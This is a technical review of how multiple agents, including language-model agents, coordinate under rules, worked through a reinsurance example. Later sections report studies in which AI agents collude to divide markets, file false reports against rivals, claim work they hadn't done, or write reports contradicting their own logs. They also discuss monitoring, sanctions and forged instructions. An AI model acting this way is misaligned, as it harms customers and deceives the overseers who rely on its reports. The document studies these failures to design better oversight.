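Dong's Lemma 1 suggests a more mechanical way to avoid forbidden actions, which is to replace any forbidden joint action the agents' policy would select with the closest permitted one. The policy can be any rule by which the agents choose their actions. According to the lemma, the corrected policy never breaks a norm.

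However, there may be no single permitted pair closest to (4, 30). If one step means changing the rate by 1 percentage point or the share by 10, three permitted pairs are each two steps away.

| Nearest permitted pair | Who has to move | Premium | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 10) | Capital | $0.4 million | $10 million |
| (5, 20) | Both | $1.0 million | $20 million |
| (6, 30) | Pricing | $1.8 million | $30 million |

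Suppose Pricing keeps the rate at 4 percent because it expects Capital to cut the share to 10 percent, while Capital keeps the share at 30 percent because it expects Pricing to raise the rate to 6 percent. The two agents then stay at (4, 30).

Other mismatches are possible. Each rate and each share appears in exactly one of the three targets, so agents that choose their targets separately can end up at any of the nine pairs. If they choose at random, they have a one in three chance of reaching a forbidden pair.

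Dong avoids this by assuming a fixed tie-breaking rule, such as "take the smallest share", which selects (4, 10). The rule needs some thought, because the three options differ greatly in premium and risk. The measure of distance also needs thought, because with straight-line distance across the grid, (5, 20) is closer than the other two and there is no tie.

Even with a tie-breaking rule, the correction needs a program with access to both choices. Suppose Pricing tosses a coin to choose 4 or 6 percent, and Capital tosses another to choose 10 or 30 percent. A quarter of the time they choose (4, 30), which the program replaces with (5, 20). The agents can't reproduce the corrected results by tossing different coins separately, because Pricing would still have to choose 4 percent sometimes and Capital 30 percent sometimes, so they would sometimes choose (4, 30).

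This example also shows that Dong states the lemma too strongly. Under the lemma, the correction leaves the probability of every permitted action unchanged, but here the probability of (5, 20) rises from zero to a quarter. An accurate version would state that the correction changes nothing when the agents have already chosen a permitted pair.

The program also needs access to the state, since (4, 30) needs correcting only when the hazard is high and the buffer is thin. Lemma 1 is therefore best read as describing a safety check just before signing. It doesn't show how agents could reach a permitted pair through messages.

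### Do the talks end in an equilibrium?

Proposition 2 is meant to fill that gap. It says that every episode has at least one equilibrium outcome, under these assumptions:

- There are finitely many states and joint actions, and the permitted set isn't empty.
- If the agents choose a forbidden action, supervising agents eventually make them revise it to a permitted one.
- The talks end after a finite number of rounds.

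In Dong's proof, the action is permitted and no critique is open when the talks end. The action must also be stable, because if one agent could still improve the score by a permitted change, further proposals could have reached that change, and the talks would not have ended.

That last step doesn't follow, because talks end when nobody objects, and this can happen before any agent has looked for an improvement. Suppose head office scores contracts by their premium, as a percentage of the 100 million dollar limit, and gives zero to any contract with a share above 20 percent. The agents in the run above stopped at (5, 20), which scores 1.0. Pricing could have improved on this by itself by raising the rate to 6 percent, since (6, 20) is permitted and scores 1.2. The outcome is therefore feasible and consistent but not stable.

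An equilibrium does exist in this case, for a much simpler reason. Only six pairs are permitted, so at least one has the highest score, here (6, 20), and no agent can improve on it by acting alone. But this argument doesn't involve messages, so it can't show that exchanging them would lead the agents to that pair.

The simple argument also does not cover consistency. Suppose head office scored contracts by premium alone, while Capital still objected to every 30 percent share. A critique would be open at (6, 30), and at each of the other five permitted pairs one agent could raise the premium by a permitted change, so no outcome would meet all three conditions. To prevent this, a designer should make sure that whatever Capital objects to also lowers the score.

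The agents can easily add stability by checking for improvements before signing. Each agent in turn looks for a permitted change to its own choice that would raise the score, and makes it if there is one. Each change raises the score, so the agents never return to an earlier pair, and with six permitted pairs they can make at most five changes.

The agents have to take turns. In the points table above, (6, 20) scores 2. Pricing could gain a point by lowering the rate to 5 percent, and Capital could gain two by raising the share to 30. If both act at once, they reach (5, 30), which is forbidden.

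The assumption that talks end is also a large one. Having finitely many options doesn't guarantee it, because agents can keep repeating the same proposals. For example, Pricing might propose (6, 30), and Capital might object that the share is too large. Pricing then offers (4, 10), Hazard objects that 4 percent is too low for such a dangerous coast, and Pricing goes back to (6, 30). Nothing in the protocol prevents them from repeating this forever. A limit on the number of rounds, like the one in Prakash's system, would end the talks, but not necessarily at an equilibrium.

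### Asynchronous backtracking

Agents can avoid going round in circles if they remember which combinations have failed. Yokoo, Durfee and colleagues (1998), in *The Distributed Constraint Satisfaction Problem*, describe an algorithm that does this, called asynchronous backtracking. Each agent chooses the value of one variable, and some pairs of agents share a constraint on their values. The agents have a fixed order of priority and send two main types of message:

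- An "ok?" message tells a lower-priority agent which value the sender has chosen.
- A "nogood" message tells a higher-priority agent that a certain combination of values can't be part of any solution.

Their three-agent example is easier to follow if the agents are wireless access points, which *Distributed Problem Solving* (Yeoh and Yokoo, 2012) uses to illustrate this kind of problem. Access point C overlaps with both A and B, and overlapping points must use different channels. A and C can each use channel 1 or 2, but B can only use channel 2. Priority is alphabetical.

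1. A chooses channel 1 and B chooses channel 2. Both send C an "ok?" message.
2. C can't use channel 1 because of A or channel 2 because of B. It sends the nogood "A = 1 and B = 2" to B, which has the lower priority of the two.
3. B doesn't overlap with A and so has not been following A's choices. It now asks A to send them. A is still on channel 1, and B has no other channel to try, so "A = 1" is impossible by itself. B sends this shorter nogood to A.
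4. A changes to channel 2 and tells B and C.
5. C chooses channel 1. All the constraints now hold, and nobody has anything more to send.

If A had been able to use only channel 1, it would have run out of options at step 4 and derived the empty nogood. The empty nogood rules out every combination of choices, which proves that the problem has no solution, so the algorithm stops.

A nogood is more useful than most critiques because it specifies exactly which combination has failed, and the receiver stores it as a new constraint. The receiver can also tell whether the objection still applies, so if A has already moved to channel 2, B can disregard the nogood "A = 1 and B = 2". The sender doesn't have to explain its reasons, so Capital could rule out a combination without revealing the company's accounts.

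### Why the search always ends

The proof considers the agents from highest to lowest priority. A receives only nogoods, and each one permanently rules out one of its values. A therefore either settles on a value or runs out of values and derives the empty nogood.

Now suppose A has settled. Any nogood that B receives can involve only A and B, and since A's value no longer changes, each one rules out another of B's values. If B ran out of values, it would send A a nogood and force A to change its value, which is impossible because A has settled. So B must settle as well. The same argument applies to C and any further agents.

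Once all the agents have settled, every constraint holds. If a constraint were broken, the lower-priority of the two agents it links would have changed its value or sent a nogood.

Dong's protocol has no fixed priority or stored nogoods, so this proof doesn't apply to it. But the algorithm could run on the reinsurance problem. Suppose head office now requires a share of at least 20 percent, and Pricing has priority over Capital. Pricing sends "ok?" with a rate of 4 percent. At that rate the regulator allows only a 10 percent share, so Capital replies with the nogood "rate = 4". Pricing sends "ok?" with a rate of 5 percent, and Capital takes a 20 percent share. The agents have used three messages and will never try a rate of 4 percent again.

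The guarantee has practical limits. In the worst case, the search time grows exponentially with the number of variables. The algorithm also assumes that every message eventually arrives, and that messages from one agent to another arrive in the order sent. An agent that receives no messages can't tell whether all the agents have settled or a message is still on its way, so Yokoo and colleagues rely on a separate program to detect when the search has ended.

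A bad choice by a high-priority agent can be especially slow to correct, because the agents below it must first exhaust their own options. Yokoo and colleagues offer a second version, in which an agent that finds no workable value moves to the top of the order. This version solved problems that the fixed-order version could not solve in a reasonable time, including placing 1,000 queens on a chessboard so that none threatens another. Its guarantee holds only if agents remember every nogood, and there may be exponentially many. With room for only ten, the agents still solved all the test problems.

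### Finding the best permitted action

Asynchronous backtracking stops at the first solution it finds. In the reinsurance example that was (5, 20), although (6, 20) was also permitted and earned more. *An Asynchronous Complete Method for Distributed Constraint Optimization* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2003) presents ADOPT, an algorithm that finds the best solution. In ADOPT, each constraint assigns a cost to a combination of values instead of only allowing or forbidding it, and the agents minimise the total.

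The agents form a tree. VALUE messages carry choices down it, much as "ok?" messages do. COST messages, which generalise nogoods, carry up lower and upper bounds on the cost that the agents below can achieve. THRESHOLD messages set how much cost an agent accepts before trying another value, which saves repeated work.

Suppose head office again wants the highest premium with a share of at most 20 percent. The best possible premium is then 1.2 million dollars, and a contract's cost is how far its premium falls below that. Forbidden contracts have infinite cost. Pricing is at the top of the tree, with Capital below it.

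| Rate Pricing tries | Best share Capital can take | Cost Capital reports | Lowest cost still possible | Lowest cost found so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 10% | $800,000 | 0 | $800,000 |
| 5% | 20% | $200,000 | 0 | $200,000 |
| 6% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pricing moves on from each of the first two rates because a rate it hasn't tried might still cost nothing. After it tries the third, the lowest cost still possible equals the lowest cost found, which proves that no better contract exists. The agents stop at (6, 20) and don't need a separate program to detect the end.

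A designer can also set ADOPT to accept any solution within a chosen distance of the best. With a tolerance of 200,000 dollars, Pricing would stop at 5 percent without trying 6. Modi and colleagues tested this on problems where 18 agents had to choose among three colours with as few clashes as possible. Allowing up to five more clashes than necessary cut the search time about 35-fold, and the solutions were often much closer to the best than the tolerance required.

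ADOPT's worst-case time is still exponential. Yeoh and Yokoo describe an alternative called DPOP, which uses few messages, though they may be very large. In the reinsurance example, Capital would send Pricing one table listing the best result Capital could achieve at each rate. Pricing would choose 6 percent from the table and tell Capital. This is probably the easiest method for such a small problem, if Capital is willing to share the table.

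Dong says that the rounds of typed messages implement distributed constraint optimisation, citing the journal version of *ADOPT* (Modi, Shen and colleagues, 2005). But the rounds have no cost bounds and no rule for when the search is complete, so the agents can't know whether they have found the best contract.

### When language models write the messages

The proofs assume that every agent follows the algorithm exactly. A language model might depart from it in several ways, each of which removes part of the guarantee.

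| What the model does | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Misses a broken constraint and stays silent | The agents settle on a forbidden action |
| Sends a false nogood | The agents discard a good solution or wrongly conclude that none exists |
| Returns to a value that a nogood has ruled out | The search may never end |
| Reports a cost bound that is wrong | The agents may stop before finding the best action |

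Giving a model the algorithm in its prompt doesn't reliably prevent these errors. In *Symbolic Guidance for LLM Agents in Distributed Multiagent Coordination*, Rachmut, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put 16 agents on a network and gave them three tasks that need network-wide coordination. Some agents received only the task, while others also received all or part of a backtracking algorithm. The table shows the average error for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the best of the three models tested, on a logarithmic scale where 0 is perfect.

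| Task | No algorithm | Helper functions described in words | Full pseudocode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give neighbours different colours, using three colours | 2.35 | 3.15 | 2.38 |
| Form as many pairs of neighbours as possible | 1.24 | 1.02 | 2.37 |
| Choose the fewest agents that cover every link | 2.90 | 4.23 | 1.54 |

The full pseudocode helped on one task, hurt on another and made almost no difference on the third. On easier versions of the tasks, where following a simple local rule was enough, ordinary code that ran the rule solved every case.

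Rachmut and colleagues limited ordinary code to the same number of rounds as the language models. On the harder tasks, this was too few to finish the backtracking search, so the code lost its guarantee, and some of the Gemini agents did better. Limiting the rounds therefore means giving up the guarantee, whether code or a language model writes the messages.

Language models can have trouble agreeing even when they have no stake in the outcome. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents to settle on any one of the numbers they had started with. All the agents were honest, and each could write to all the others. Only 41.6 percent of 600 runs succeeded within 50 rounds. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4 percent of its runs and Qwen3-8B in 15.8 percent. Most of the failed runs timed out.

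A shared tie-breaking rule would have made this task trivial, because every agent could have announced its starting number and then adopted the smallest one. The prompt instead told agents to look at what most of the others were proposing, which doesn't help when the proposals are evenly split.

Results also depend on the task and the model. In *AgentsNet* (Grötschla, Müller and colleagues, 2025), Gemini 2.5 Pro reached agreement in 99 percent of cases when agents had to choose between 0 and 1, but solved only 62 percent of colouring problems. All these models are small or several generations old, so current ones may well do better, but a higher success rate would not prove that the search ends.

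Language-model agents may also go on revising their answers after a vote. *Reaching Agreement Among Reasoning LLM Agents* (2025) contrasts this with classical protocols such as Paxos, in which a value is final once a majority has accepted it. The program that signs the contract should therefore record each agent's acceptance and ignore later changes unless the agents formally reopen the talks.

Designers can recover some of the guarantees by adding ordinary code around the model. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (2026) studied groups that included some malicious agents. Language models often failed to agree even where classical theory guarantees that a suitable algorithm exists. Adding filters from that theory to the agents restored agreement when every agent could message every other, and improved it on some other networks.

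For the reinsurance contract, code could run the whole search while the language models read the rules and estimate the costs. The search would then be certain to end and to find the best permitted contract, but only according to the rules as the models had written them down. If a model misread the regulator's limit as 10 × (rate − 2), the code would treat (4, 20) as permitted.

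## Normative signals that agents can ignore

If a single program signs the reinsurance contract, it can refuse (4, 30), so the agents can't break the regulator's limit. Yan, Nardin and colleagues (2024) call this regimented enforcement in *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions*. Under regulated enforcement, agents can break the rule, but somebody may notice and respond.

Prevention only works if a program controls the action and can recognise a violation in advance. The signing program controls the signature but not whether Capital reports the buffer honestly, and auditors may discover a false report only when they open the accounts. Prevention also blocks exceptions that the designer didn't foresee, whereas an enforcer can consider the circumstances afterwards. In an example from Yan and colleagues, Alice has three seconds to finish a task. If she is late and isn't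 in an emergency, the system fines her, and Bob then has two seconds to collect the fine. If he fails, he is removed from the system. Bob's duty is also a rule he can ignore, so unless the chain ends in an action the software carries out itself, every enforcer would need another enforcer.

### What a normative signal can change

Suppose a regulator wants reinsurers to pool their storm records but can't force them to. Its messages can affect a reinsurer's agent in three ways.

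| What changes | Example | When it makes no difference |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent believes is required | "Reinsurers must pool their storm records" | The agent doesn't care about rules as such |
| What it expects others to do | "Nearly all reinsurers already do" | Its payoff doesn't depend on the others |
| What it expects to happen if it disobeys | "Reinsurers that refuse will pay a fine" | It doesn't expect to be caught |

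Social scientists call the first two normative and empirical expectations. Muralidharan, Kwak and An (2026), in *Behavior is Not Enough*, measured both in groups of four language-model agents. In each of 20 rounds, every agent had 10 points and chose how many to put into a common pot. The pot grew by 60 percent and the group split it equally, so each point returned 1.6 points to the group but only 0.4 to the giver. After each round, the researchers privately asked every agent what contribution was typical and what was acceptable, and included the answers in that agent's later prompts.

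Just asking these questions raised average contributions by 0.6 to 1.4 points, depending on the model. Over time, the agents came to agree more closely about what others did than about what they ought to do. Agents that had given less than they called acceptable tended to give about 0.2 points more in the next round for each point of shortfall. GPT-4o-mini was an exception, and a quarter of the time it named no acceptable contribution. All four models were small and fairly old.

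### When a public signal is enough

Two reinsurers, East and West, each hold half the storm records for one coast. Preparing the records for a shared pool costs money, and the pool is useful only if both contribute. The table gives the payoff to either reinsurer.

| | The other complies | The other violates |
|---|---|---|
| **Comply** | 3 | 0 |
| **Violate** | 2 | 2 |

If East thinks West will comply with probability p, complying is worth 3p to East on average and violating is worth 2. East should therefore comply only if p is at least two thirds.

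Suppose that one agent in five ignores all rules, and the others comply if they have received the rule and expect to gain by complying. The regulator first tries sending the rule in private messages, and each agent that gets one thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other did too.

| How the regulator sends the rule | Chance that the other has it | Highest chance that the other complies | Value of complying | Better choice |
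|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privately to each agent | 80% | 64% | 1.92 | Violate |
| Publicly to both | 100% | 80% | 2.40 | Comply |

Both private messages may arrive and still fail, because each agent doubts that the other got one. Telling East that West has the message wouldn't be enough if West still doubted that East had it. A public announcement removes both doubts by making the rule common knowledge.

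Announcing a rule publicly doesn't make it common knowledge that agents will comply. If two agents, East and West, each expect the other to ignore the announcement, both will ignore it, and their predictions will be correct. A public signal makes cooperation possible, and cooperation is more likely if agents have followed the sender's earlier rules.

Some rules can't last if agents' expectations of each other are all that supports them. *Synthesising Evolutionarily Stable Normative Systems* (Morales, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2017) models cars meeting at a junction. A car that stops gets a payoff of 0.7. A car that goes gets 1 if the other stops and 0 if they collide. "Give way to the car on the right" can last, because the car on the left would crash if it broke the rule and the car on the right would gain nothing by stopping. "Always give way" can't last, because a car that expects the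 other to stop does better by going.

### Adding a sanction

If violating brings an expected loss of s, it yields 2 − s, so an agent complies when p is at least (2 − s)/3.

| Expected loss from violating | Required chance that the other complies |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 0 |

A fine of 1 with a 50 percent chance of detection gives an expected loss of 0.5. This lowers the required chance that the other agent will comply to one half, so even the private messages, which give 64 percent, are now enough. With an expected loss above 2, each agent should comply whatever the other does. The fine also gives each agent more reason to expect the other to comply, but only if both know about it.

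*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) compared a rule on its own with a rule backed by sanctions. In each simulated market, two language-model agents ran competing firms and repeatedly chose how much of several goods to produce. Left alone, the agents often divided the market between them, which hurts customers. The researchers ran 90 markets under each of three conditions: no rule, a ban on collusion in the prompt, and a public set of rules with monitoring and sanctions. Severe collusion occurred in 50 percent of markets with no rule and in 5.6 percent with sanctions. The ban in the prompt did not reliably reduce collusion.

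The agents still chose their own quantities under the third condition, so it enforced the rules rather than making violations impossible. However, the condition added public rules, monitoring, penalties and a way back to good standing all at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed. A companion paper, also called *Institutional AI* (2026), argues that a prompt can contain a rule, but the "or else", a formal sanction, has to come from outside the prompt.

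### Punishment without a central enforcer

Agents from different companies may have no common authority to fine them. Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, argue that scattered individuals can enforce rules themselves, an idea they had worked out in a mathematical model in 2012. The model has these premises:

1. A seller serves two buyers, and sometimes has a chance to cut costs in a way that one of them regards as cheating.
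2. Nobody can force the seller to behave. A buyer can only refuse to buy for a while, and it takes a boycott by both to deter the seller.
3. Each buyer has a private view of what counts as cheating, which the other buyer and the seller can't discover in advance.
4. A public institution rules on which acts are wrongful. Everyone can predict its rulings fairly well, but it has no power to punish.

Suppose the seller charges each buyer 5 and spends 3 on each order, for a profit of 2 per buyer. Cheating one buyer saves 3. A boycott by that buyer costs the seller only 2, so cheating is still profitable, but a boycott by both costs 4. The buyers therefore need to boycott together. They can't coordinate through private complaints, but they can if both boycott whenever the institution rules against the seller.

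In the model, the second buyer boycotts a seller who cheated the first because continuing to buy would signal to the others that it no longer finds the rulings worth defending. The first buyer would then stop boycotting too, and the seller could cheat either of them. The model doesn't assume that the second buyer feels sympathy or enjoys punishing.

Suppose the goods are worth 10 to the second buyer, and a seller with nothing to fear would cheat it in one period out of five by delivering worthless goods. At a price of 5, trade is then worth an average of 0.8 × 10 − 5 = 3 per period to the buyer, which it gives up by joining a one-period boycott. If the institution condemns half of what this buyer regards as cheating, deterrence saves the buyer 10 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 1 per period, so it recovers the loss in three periods. If the institution condemned none of it, the buyer would have no reason to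 take part. Hadfield and Weingast conclude that the rulings must be public, stable and general, and that the institution must be open to arguments from everyone whose help it needs.

The model proves that such an order is possible but doesn't explain how it could start. A buyer who doesn't expect the other to join a boycott has no reason to begin one. The model also assumes that a boycott needs both buyers. With a thousand buyers, each could leave the boycott to the rest, and the institution could ignore anyone whose help it didn't need. According to the 2012 article, the rules in its model might protect an elite and leave out a peasant.

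For software, the more serious weakness is that a single missed boycott ends cooperation permanently, and a lost message or a misread ruling looks the same as a refusal to take part. Hadfield and Weingast suspect that the arrangement could survive some mistakes, but they haven't proved it. *Blogging the ARPS* (2014) objects that the later article explains legal order but not the rule of law, because fair courts can exist alongside officials who imprison people without trial. An operator who shut down agents for reasons outside the published rules would raise the same problem.

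### Sanctions, messages and hints

An enforcer can also warn an agent before punishing it. Tzeng, Ajmeri and Singh (2024), in *Norm Enforcement with a Soft Touch*, tested this in a simulated pandemic with 100 agents, 30 of them infected at the start. The agents, which were not language models, learned by trial and error whether to stay at home or visit a park, café or clinic. Healthy agents could respond to an infected agent in public with a sanction (forced quarantine), an explicit message that such behaviour leads to quarantine, or a hint, such as acting coldly. The paper's proposed design, Nest, combined sanctions with hints.

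To keep the comparison fair, they fixed the total amount of communication. Agents in the sanctions-only society had a 38 percent chance of receiving a sanction. In the mixed societies, agents had a 20 percent chance of receiving a sanction and an 18 percent chance of receiving a softer signal. The table gives averages over 20 runs.

| Society | Healthy | Dead | Infected agents who stay at home | Vaccinated |
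|---|---|---|---|---|
| No signals | 46% | 41% | 61% | 82% |
| Sanctions only | 78% | 20% | 96% | 37% |
| Sanctions and explicit messages | 76% | 21% | 95% | 35% |
| Sanctions and expressed emotions | 67% | 29% | 95% | 33% |
| Sanctions and hints (Nest) | 98% | 2% | 99% | 94% |

Explicit messages replaced almost half the sanctions with little change in the results. Nest's lead is harder to interpret. In the learning rule, an explicit message counted only as a warning of a possible sanction, while a hint counted both as a warning and as an immediate reward or penalty. Hints may have worked better because of this extra reward rather than their subtlety. Much of the benefit probably came from vaccination, which the original norm didn't mention. Tzeng and colleagues assumed that every signal was honest and that the receivers could interpret it.

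### Working out an unstated rule

Language models don't always understand such signals. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija et al., 2026) put a newcomer into a group of agents discussing difficult exam questions. The group had a hidden rule, such as including a star symbol or writing "plok" instead of "therefore". If the newcomer's message followed the rule, the others shared their reasoning, which made the newcomer more accurate. Otherwise, they answered only "No response." The study used 48 arbitrary rules so that the model couldn't have learned them in training.

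A newcomer that remembered only its last ten discussions mostly failed to learn the rule. Its accuracy stayed below 30 percent even with a strong model, though the test was slightly unfair because the newcomer's prompt never mentioned that the group had a rule. Newcomers did better when a second step rewrote each message to fit the group's habits, and the best of these methods followed the rule about 61 percent of the time. Rules that needed one small insertion were the easiest, with accuracy averaging 61 percent across methods and models, compared with 17 percent for rules that required an exact count.

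The researchers then gave some group members personal habits that the group didn't enforce, and the newcomers copied these too. In one case the rule was to include a lightning symbol, and the newcomer's description of the rule correctly named the symbol but added a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". One method told the model to match the group's past conversations, so copying was to be expected. But newcomers also copied the habits under a method that asked the model for the smallest rule that explained the refusals.

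Making the habits use up more of the newcomer's word limit didn't help. When the newcomer had only 200 words and other agents did things like opening with a sonnet, Gemma 4 31B, the best model for the rewriting step, lost more than half of both its accuracy and its rule-following. Children, by contrast, copy fewer pointless actions when copying puts them at a disadvantage.

An agent that receives "no response" can infer that something was wrong but not what. A constraint that states the rule removes this uncertainty, and *NormAct* (2026) gives an idea of how much that helps. It tested agents on everyday tasks with unspoken norms, such as washing used dishes and staying out of private rooms.

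| What the agent receives | Followed the norm | Followed the norm and finished the task |
|---|---|---|
| No cue | 24.7% | 20.3% |
| The general kind of norm | 43.9% | 34.5% |
| The specific norm | 63.8% | 50.6% |

For private rooms, a specific cue raised compliance from 0.7 to 71.3 percent. As the cues became clearer, fewer agents failed because they hadn't thought of the norm, and more failed because they put the task first. Better wording can fix the first problem, but the second needs another remedy, such as a sanction or a software check.

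### When agents punish one another

Hadfield and Weingast's buyers punish only acts that a neutral institution has condemned. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, show what can happen without such an institution. Language-model agents competed to market products on social media, to run the most popular chatbot, or to catch fish from a shared lake. All received the norms in their prompts, and any agent could report another for breaking them. At first, a single report removed the accused agent.

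Half of the agents ran on a model that the researchers had trained on bad medical advice and insecure code, unrelated to these tasks. These agents broke the norms more often, and in the marketing and chatbot tasks they filed false reports to get rid of competitors. Good agents disappeared nearly as fast as bad ones. In the lake task, the same agents' reports were mostly accurate, probably because overfishing harms everyone, so rivals gain by reporting it truthfully.

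Ye and Steinhardt got better results by keeping a reliability score for each agent and increasing the penalties for repeated misconduct. Their best system removed half as many good agents as the original and caught the same share of bad ones. No version was best in every setting, but the results support judging a report partly by the sender's record.

Agents can also punish the wrong behaviour without planning to cheat. In games like the one with the common pot, people usually contribute more when they can pay to punish one another. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found that four of the nine language models it could compare contributed less. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) suggests a possible reason. In its models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, agents that gave more received more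 punishment. Only the 32-billion-parameter model aimed its punishment at agents that gave little. A designer who copies an institution from human society should therefore test it on the models that will use it.

### Harmful and pointless norms

A norm can last even if it does no good. Suppose a group of agents ignores any message that doesn't begin with "zorbax". Adding the word reduces the sender's utility by 1, but losing the others' help reduces it by 2, so every agent adds it. They would all be better off without the rule, but any agent that stopped adding the word alone would be worse off. Wynn and colleagues cite earlier theoretical work which found that enforcement can stabilise almost any arbitrary rule.

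The firms that divided up a market had settled on a pattern that suited both and harmed their customers. Neither had to announce it as a rule, because each could see from the other's output what to expect. More communication between agents wouldn't solve this, and might make collusion easier. In the experiment by Muralidharan and colleagues, group discussion made agents' contributions more alike over time but didn't reliably raise them. A group's agreement is no evidence that its pattern is good, so somebody outside the group has to judge that.

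### Signals from senders without authority

An unauthorised constraint can change what agents do even though it doesn't change what is permitted. Suppose another reinsurer, with no power over East or West, announces that all storm records must go into the pool. If East and West each think the other will follow the announcement with probability at least two thirds, both should contribute. A forged order to withhold records could break up a working pool in the same way.

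Spotting the forgery may not protect an agent. If East knows the order is fake but thinks West probably believed it, East should still withhold its records. The software should therefore check a sender's authority before distributing a constraint, rather than leave that check to each receiver. If a forged constraint gets through, the correction must be as public as the forgery.

### Stating a rule and breaking it

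The agents that filed false reports had the norms in their prompts. In NormAct, more than a third of the trials with a specific cue still ended in a violation. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the gap between judging correctly and behaving well grows when models act as agents. Models that do well on tests of moral judgement can still act destructively when their goals conflict or others pressure them. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites studies in which agents agreed to instructions about how to work and then broke them, claimed to have finished work they hadn't, or wrote reports that didn't match their own action logs.

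An agent's reply that it understands a constraint, or even that it has complied, is therefore weak evidence of compliance. Even if Pricing confirms that it will respect the regulator's limit, the software should run its check before signing. When the software can't check an action in advance, it should check the record of what the agent did rather than the agent's own account.

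## Whether typed messages improve the work of language-model agents

Labels let software enforce rules, such as delaying a contract while a critique is open. Experiments are needed to determine whether labels also help agents make better decisions, but most published experiments change several other things along with the labels.

### What a fair test keeps the same

Suppose a designer runs the Hazard, Capital and Pricing agents twice on the same contracts, once with plain messages and once with Dong's four labels. Both versions need the same models, roles, information, instructions and number of rounds. If the prompt for the labelled version also tells Capital to mention the buffer first, the agents may do better because of that advice rather than the labels.

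A version with no messages at all is useful too, because agents often change their answers when they reconsider alone, as they did in Hao and colleagues' study. With such a control, *Beyond Final Accuracy* (2026) measures the effect of a message over N cases as

ΔAcc = (N_gain − N_loss) / N

where N_gain counts the cases that are right with the message and wrong without it, and N_loss counts the reverse. If a message corrects 30 cases out of 200 and spoils 20, accuracy rises by 5 percentage points. The same formula can compare labelled messages with plain ones.

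Labels could help because the receiving model understands the message better, or because the surrounding software acts on the label. Separating the two takes three versions:

| Version | What the agents read | What the software does after the last round |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | The text | Signs the contract |
| Labels only | The text and its label | Signs the contract |
| Labels and rules | The text and its label | Signs unless a critique is open |

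*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) similarly compares unstructured messages, structured messages, and structured messages that software also verifies. Two Llama models each ran 30 negotiations with each kind of message. They succeeded in 90 to 97 percent of the unstructured negotiations and in all the structured ones, a difference of one to three negotiations out of 30. The task was too easy to show much more, since verification could not improve on a perfect success rate, but verification did make the results more even, especially for the smaller model.

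Such a test also has to use language models as the agents. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) presents an exchange with message types for inviting, making, accepting and rejecting offers, but the agents in its experiments were short Python programs. The main measurements were message counts and delays of a few thousandths of a second. Lorenzoni and colleagues argue that the results carry over because a language model could send the same messages. That may be true of the delivery software, but scripted messages can't show whether a model would choose the right message type or strike a better deal.

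### A typed team against a single model

Dong tested the four message types on 500 synthetic reinsurance contracts, with three random seeds. A program generated each contract's wording together with a structured version of its terms, so Dong could check exactly which clauses a system had misread. The test compared four systems: fixed rules, a single language model with access to the simulators, the full team with typed messages, and the same team without its governance and human-oversight agents. The last three used the same language model.

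The full team did best on every outcome. Its error rate in reading clauses was 0.10, compared with 0.14 for the single model and 0.19 for the fixed rules. Its prices also varied least, with 0.63 times the variance of the fixed rules, compared with 0.82 times for the single model. Capital efficiency, the expected return per unit of required capital, was 0.83 for the team, 0.79 for the single model and 0.74 for the fixed rules. The team flagged 18 percent of contracts for human review, compared with 31 percent for the single model and 42 percent for the fixed rules.

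Without the two supervising agents, the team still beat the single model on price variance (0.72), capital efficiency (0.81) and referrals to people (27 percent). But its error rate in reading clauses rose to 0.16, worse than the single model's. This team still sent typed messages, so the types were not enough to keep it from misreading contracts. One agent interprets the wording and sends the result to the others as a state report, so a mistake there may spread to all of them unless somebody checks it.

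In the paper's abstract, Dong credits the typed messages with measurably improving stability and compliance with norms. The experiment can't support this, because no version of the team sends untyped messages. The single model doesn't use typed messages, but it also lacks the separate roles and the supervision. The team averaged 6.8 message rounds and the single model 11.2 reasoning steps, but this doesn't show that the team needed less effort, since a round can involve work by several agents.

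### Deliberation with fourteen acts

Prakash's system comes closer to a fair test, because one version removes the message types. Four copies of Gemini 2.5 Flash take the roles of Framer, Explorer, Challenger and Integrator. The agents label each message with a stance (such as critical or exploratory), a purpose, and one of fourteen acts. If a message doesn't fit the format, the software rejects it and prompts the agent again.

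| Family | Acts | What an agent might write about the reinsurance contract |
|---|---|---|
| Orienting | frame, clarify, reframe | "The real question is how large a loss we could survive" |
| Generative | propose, extend, spawn | "We could take 20 percent at a rate of 6" |
| Critical | ask, challenge | "That assumes the buffer is ample" |
| Integrative | bridge, synthesize, recall | "Both plans depend on the size of the buffer" |
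| Epistemic | ground, update | "The accounts have changed my mind" |
| Decisional | recommend | "We should sign at a 10 percent share" |

*Spawn* opens a separate session on part of the problem, and *recall* brings back its result.

The agents first write proposals independently, and the system groups these into at most five options. The agents then challenge and revise the options, cut them to three and score them. The session ends if one option is clearly ahead or no serious objection remains. If neither happens within two rounds, a fixed procedure picks the winner. It first compares the options in pairs. If this and other tests don't settle the matter, the Integrator chooses between the top two. Fifty-one percent of sessions needed this procedure. Limits on separate sessions keep the total to 50 rounds, so the talks always end, though the decision may not be a good one.

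Prakash compared the system with four simpler ones on 45 tasks, such as designing software or analysing a policy. Another language model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table also gives the average number of tokens used per task. Tokens are the pieces of words that language models read and write.

| System | All 45 tasks | Five tasks with scattered information | Five routine tasks | Tokens per task |
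|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 8.84 | 9.25 | 7.88 | 3,809 |
| Four separate answers, best one chosen | 8.78 | 9.30 | 8.86 | 31,987 |
| One agent, several attempts | 8.65 | 9.08 | 8.96 | 21,249 |
| Deliberation with fourteen acts | 8.24 | 9.56 | 5.39 | 237,565 |
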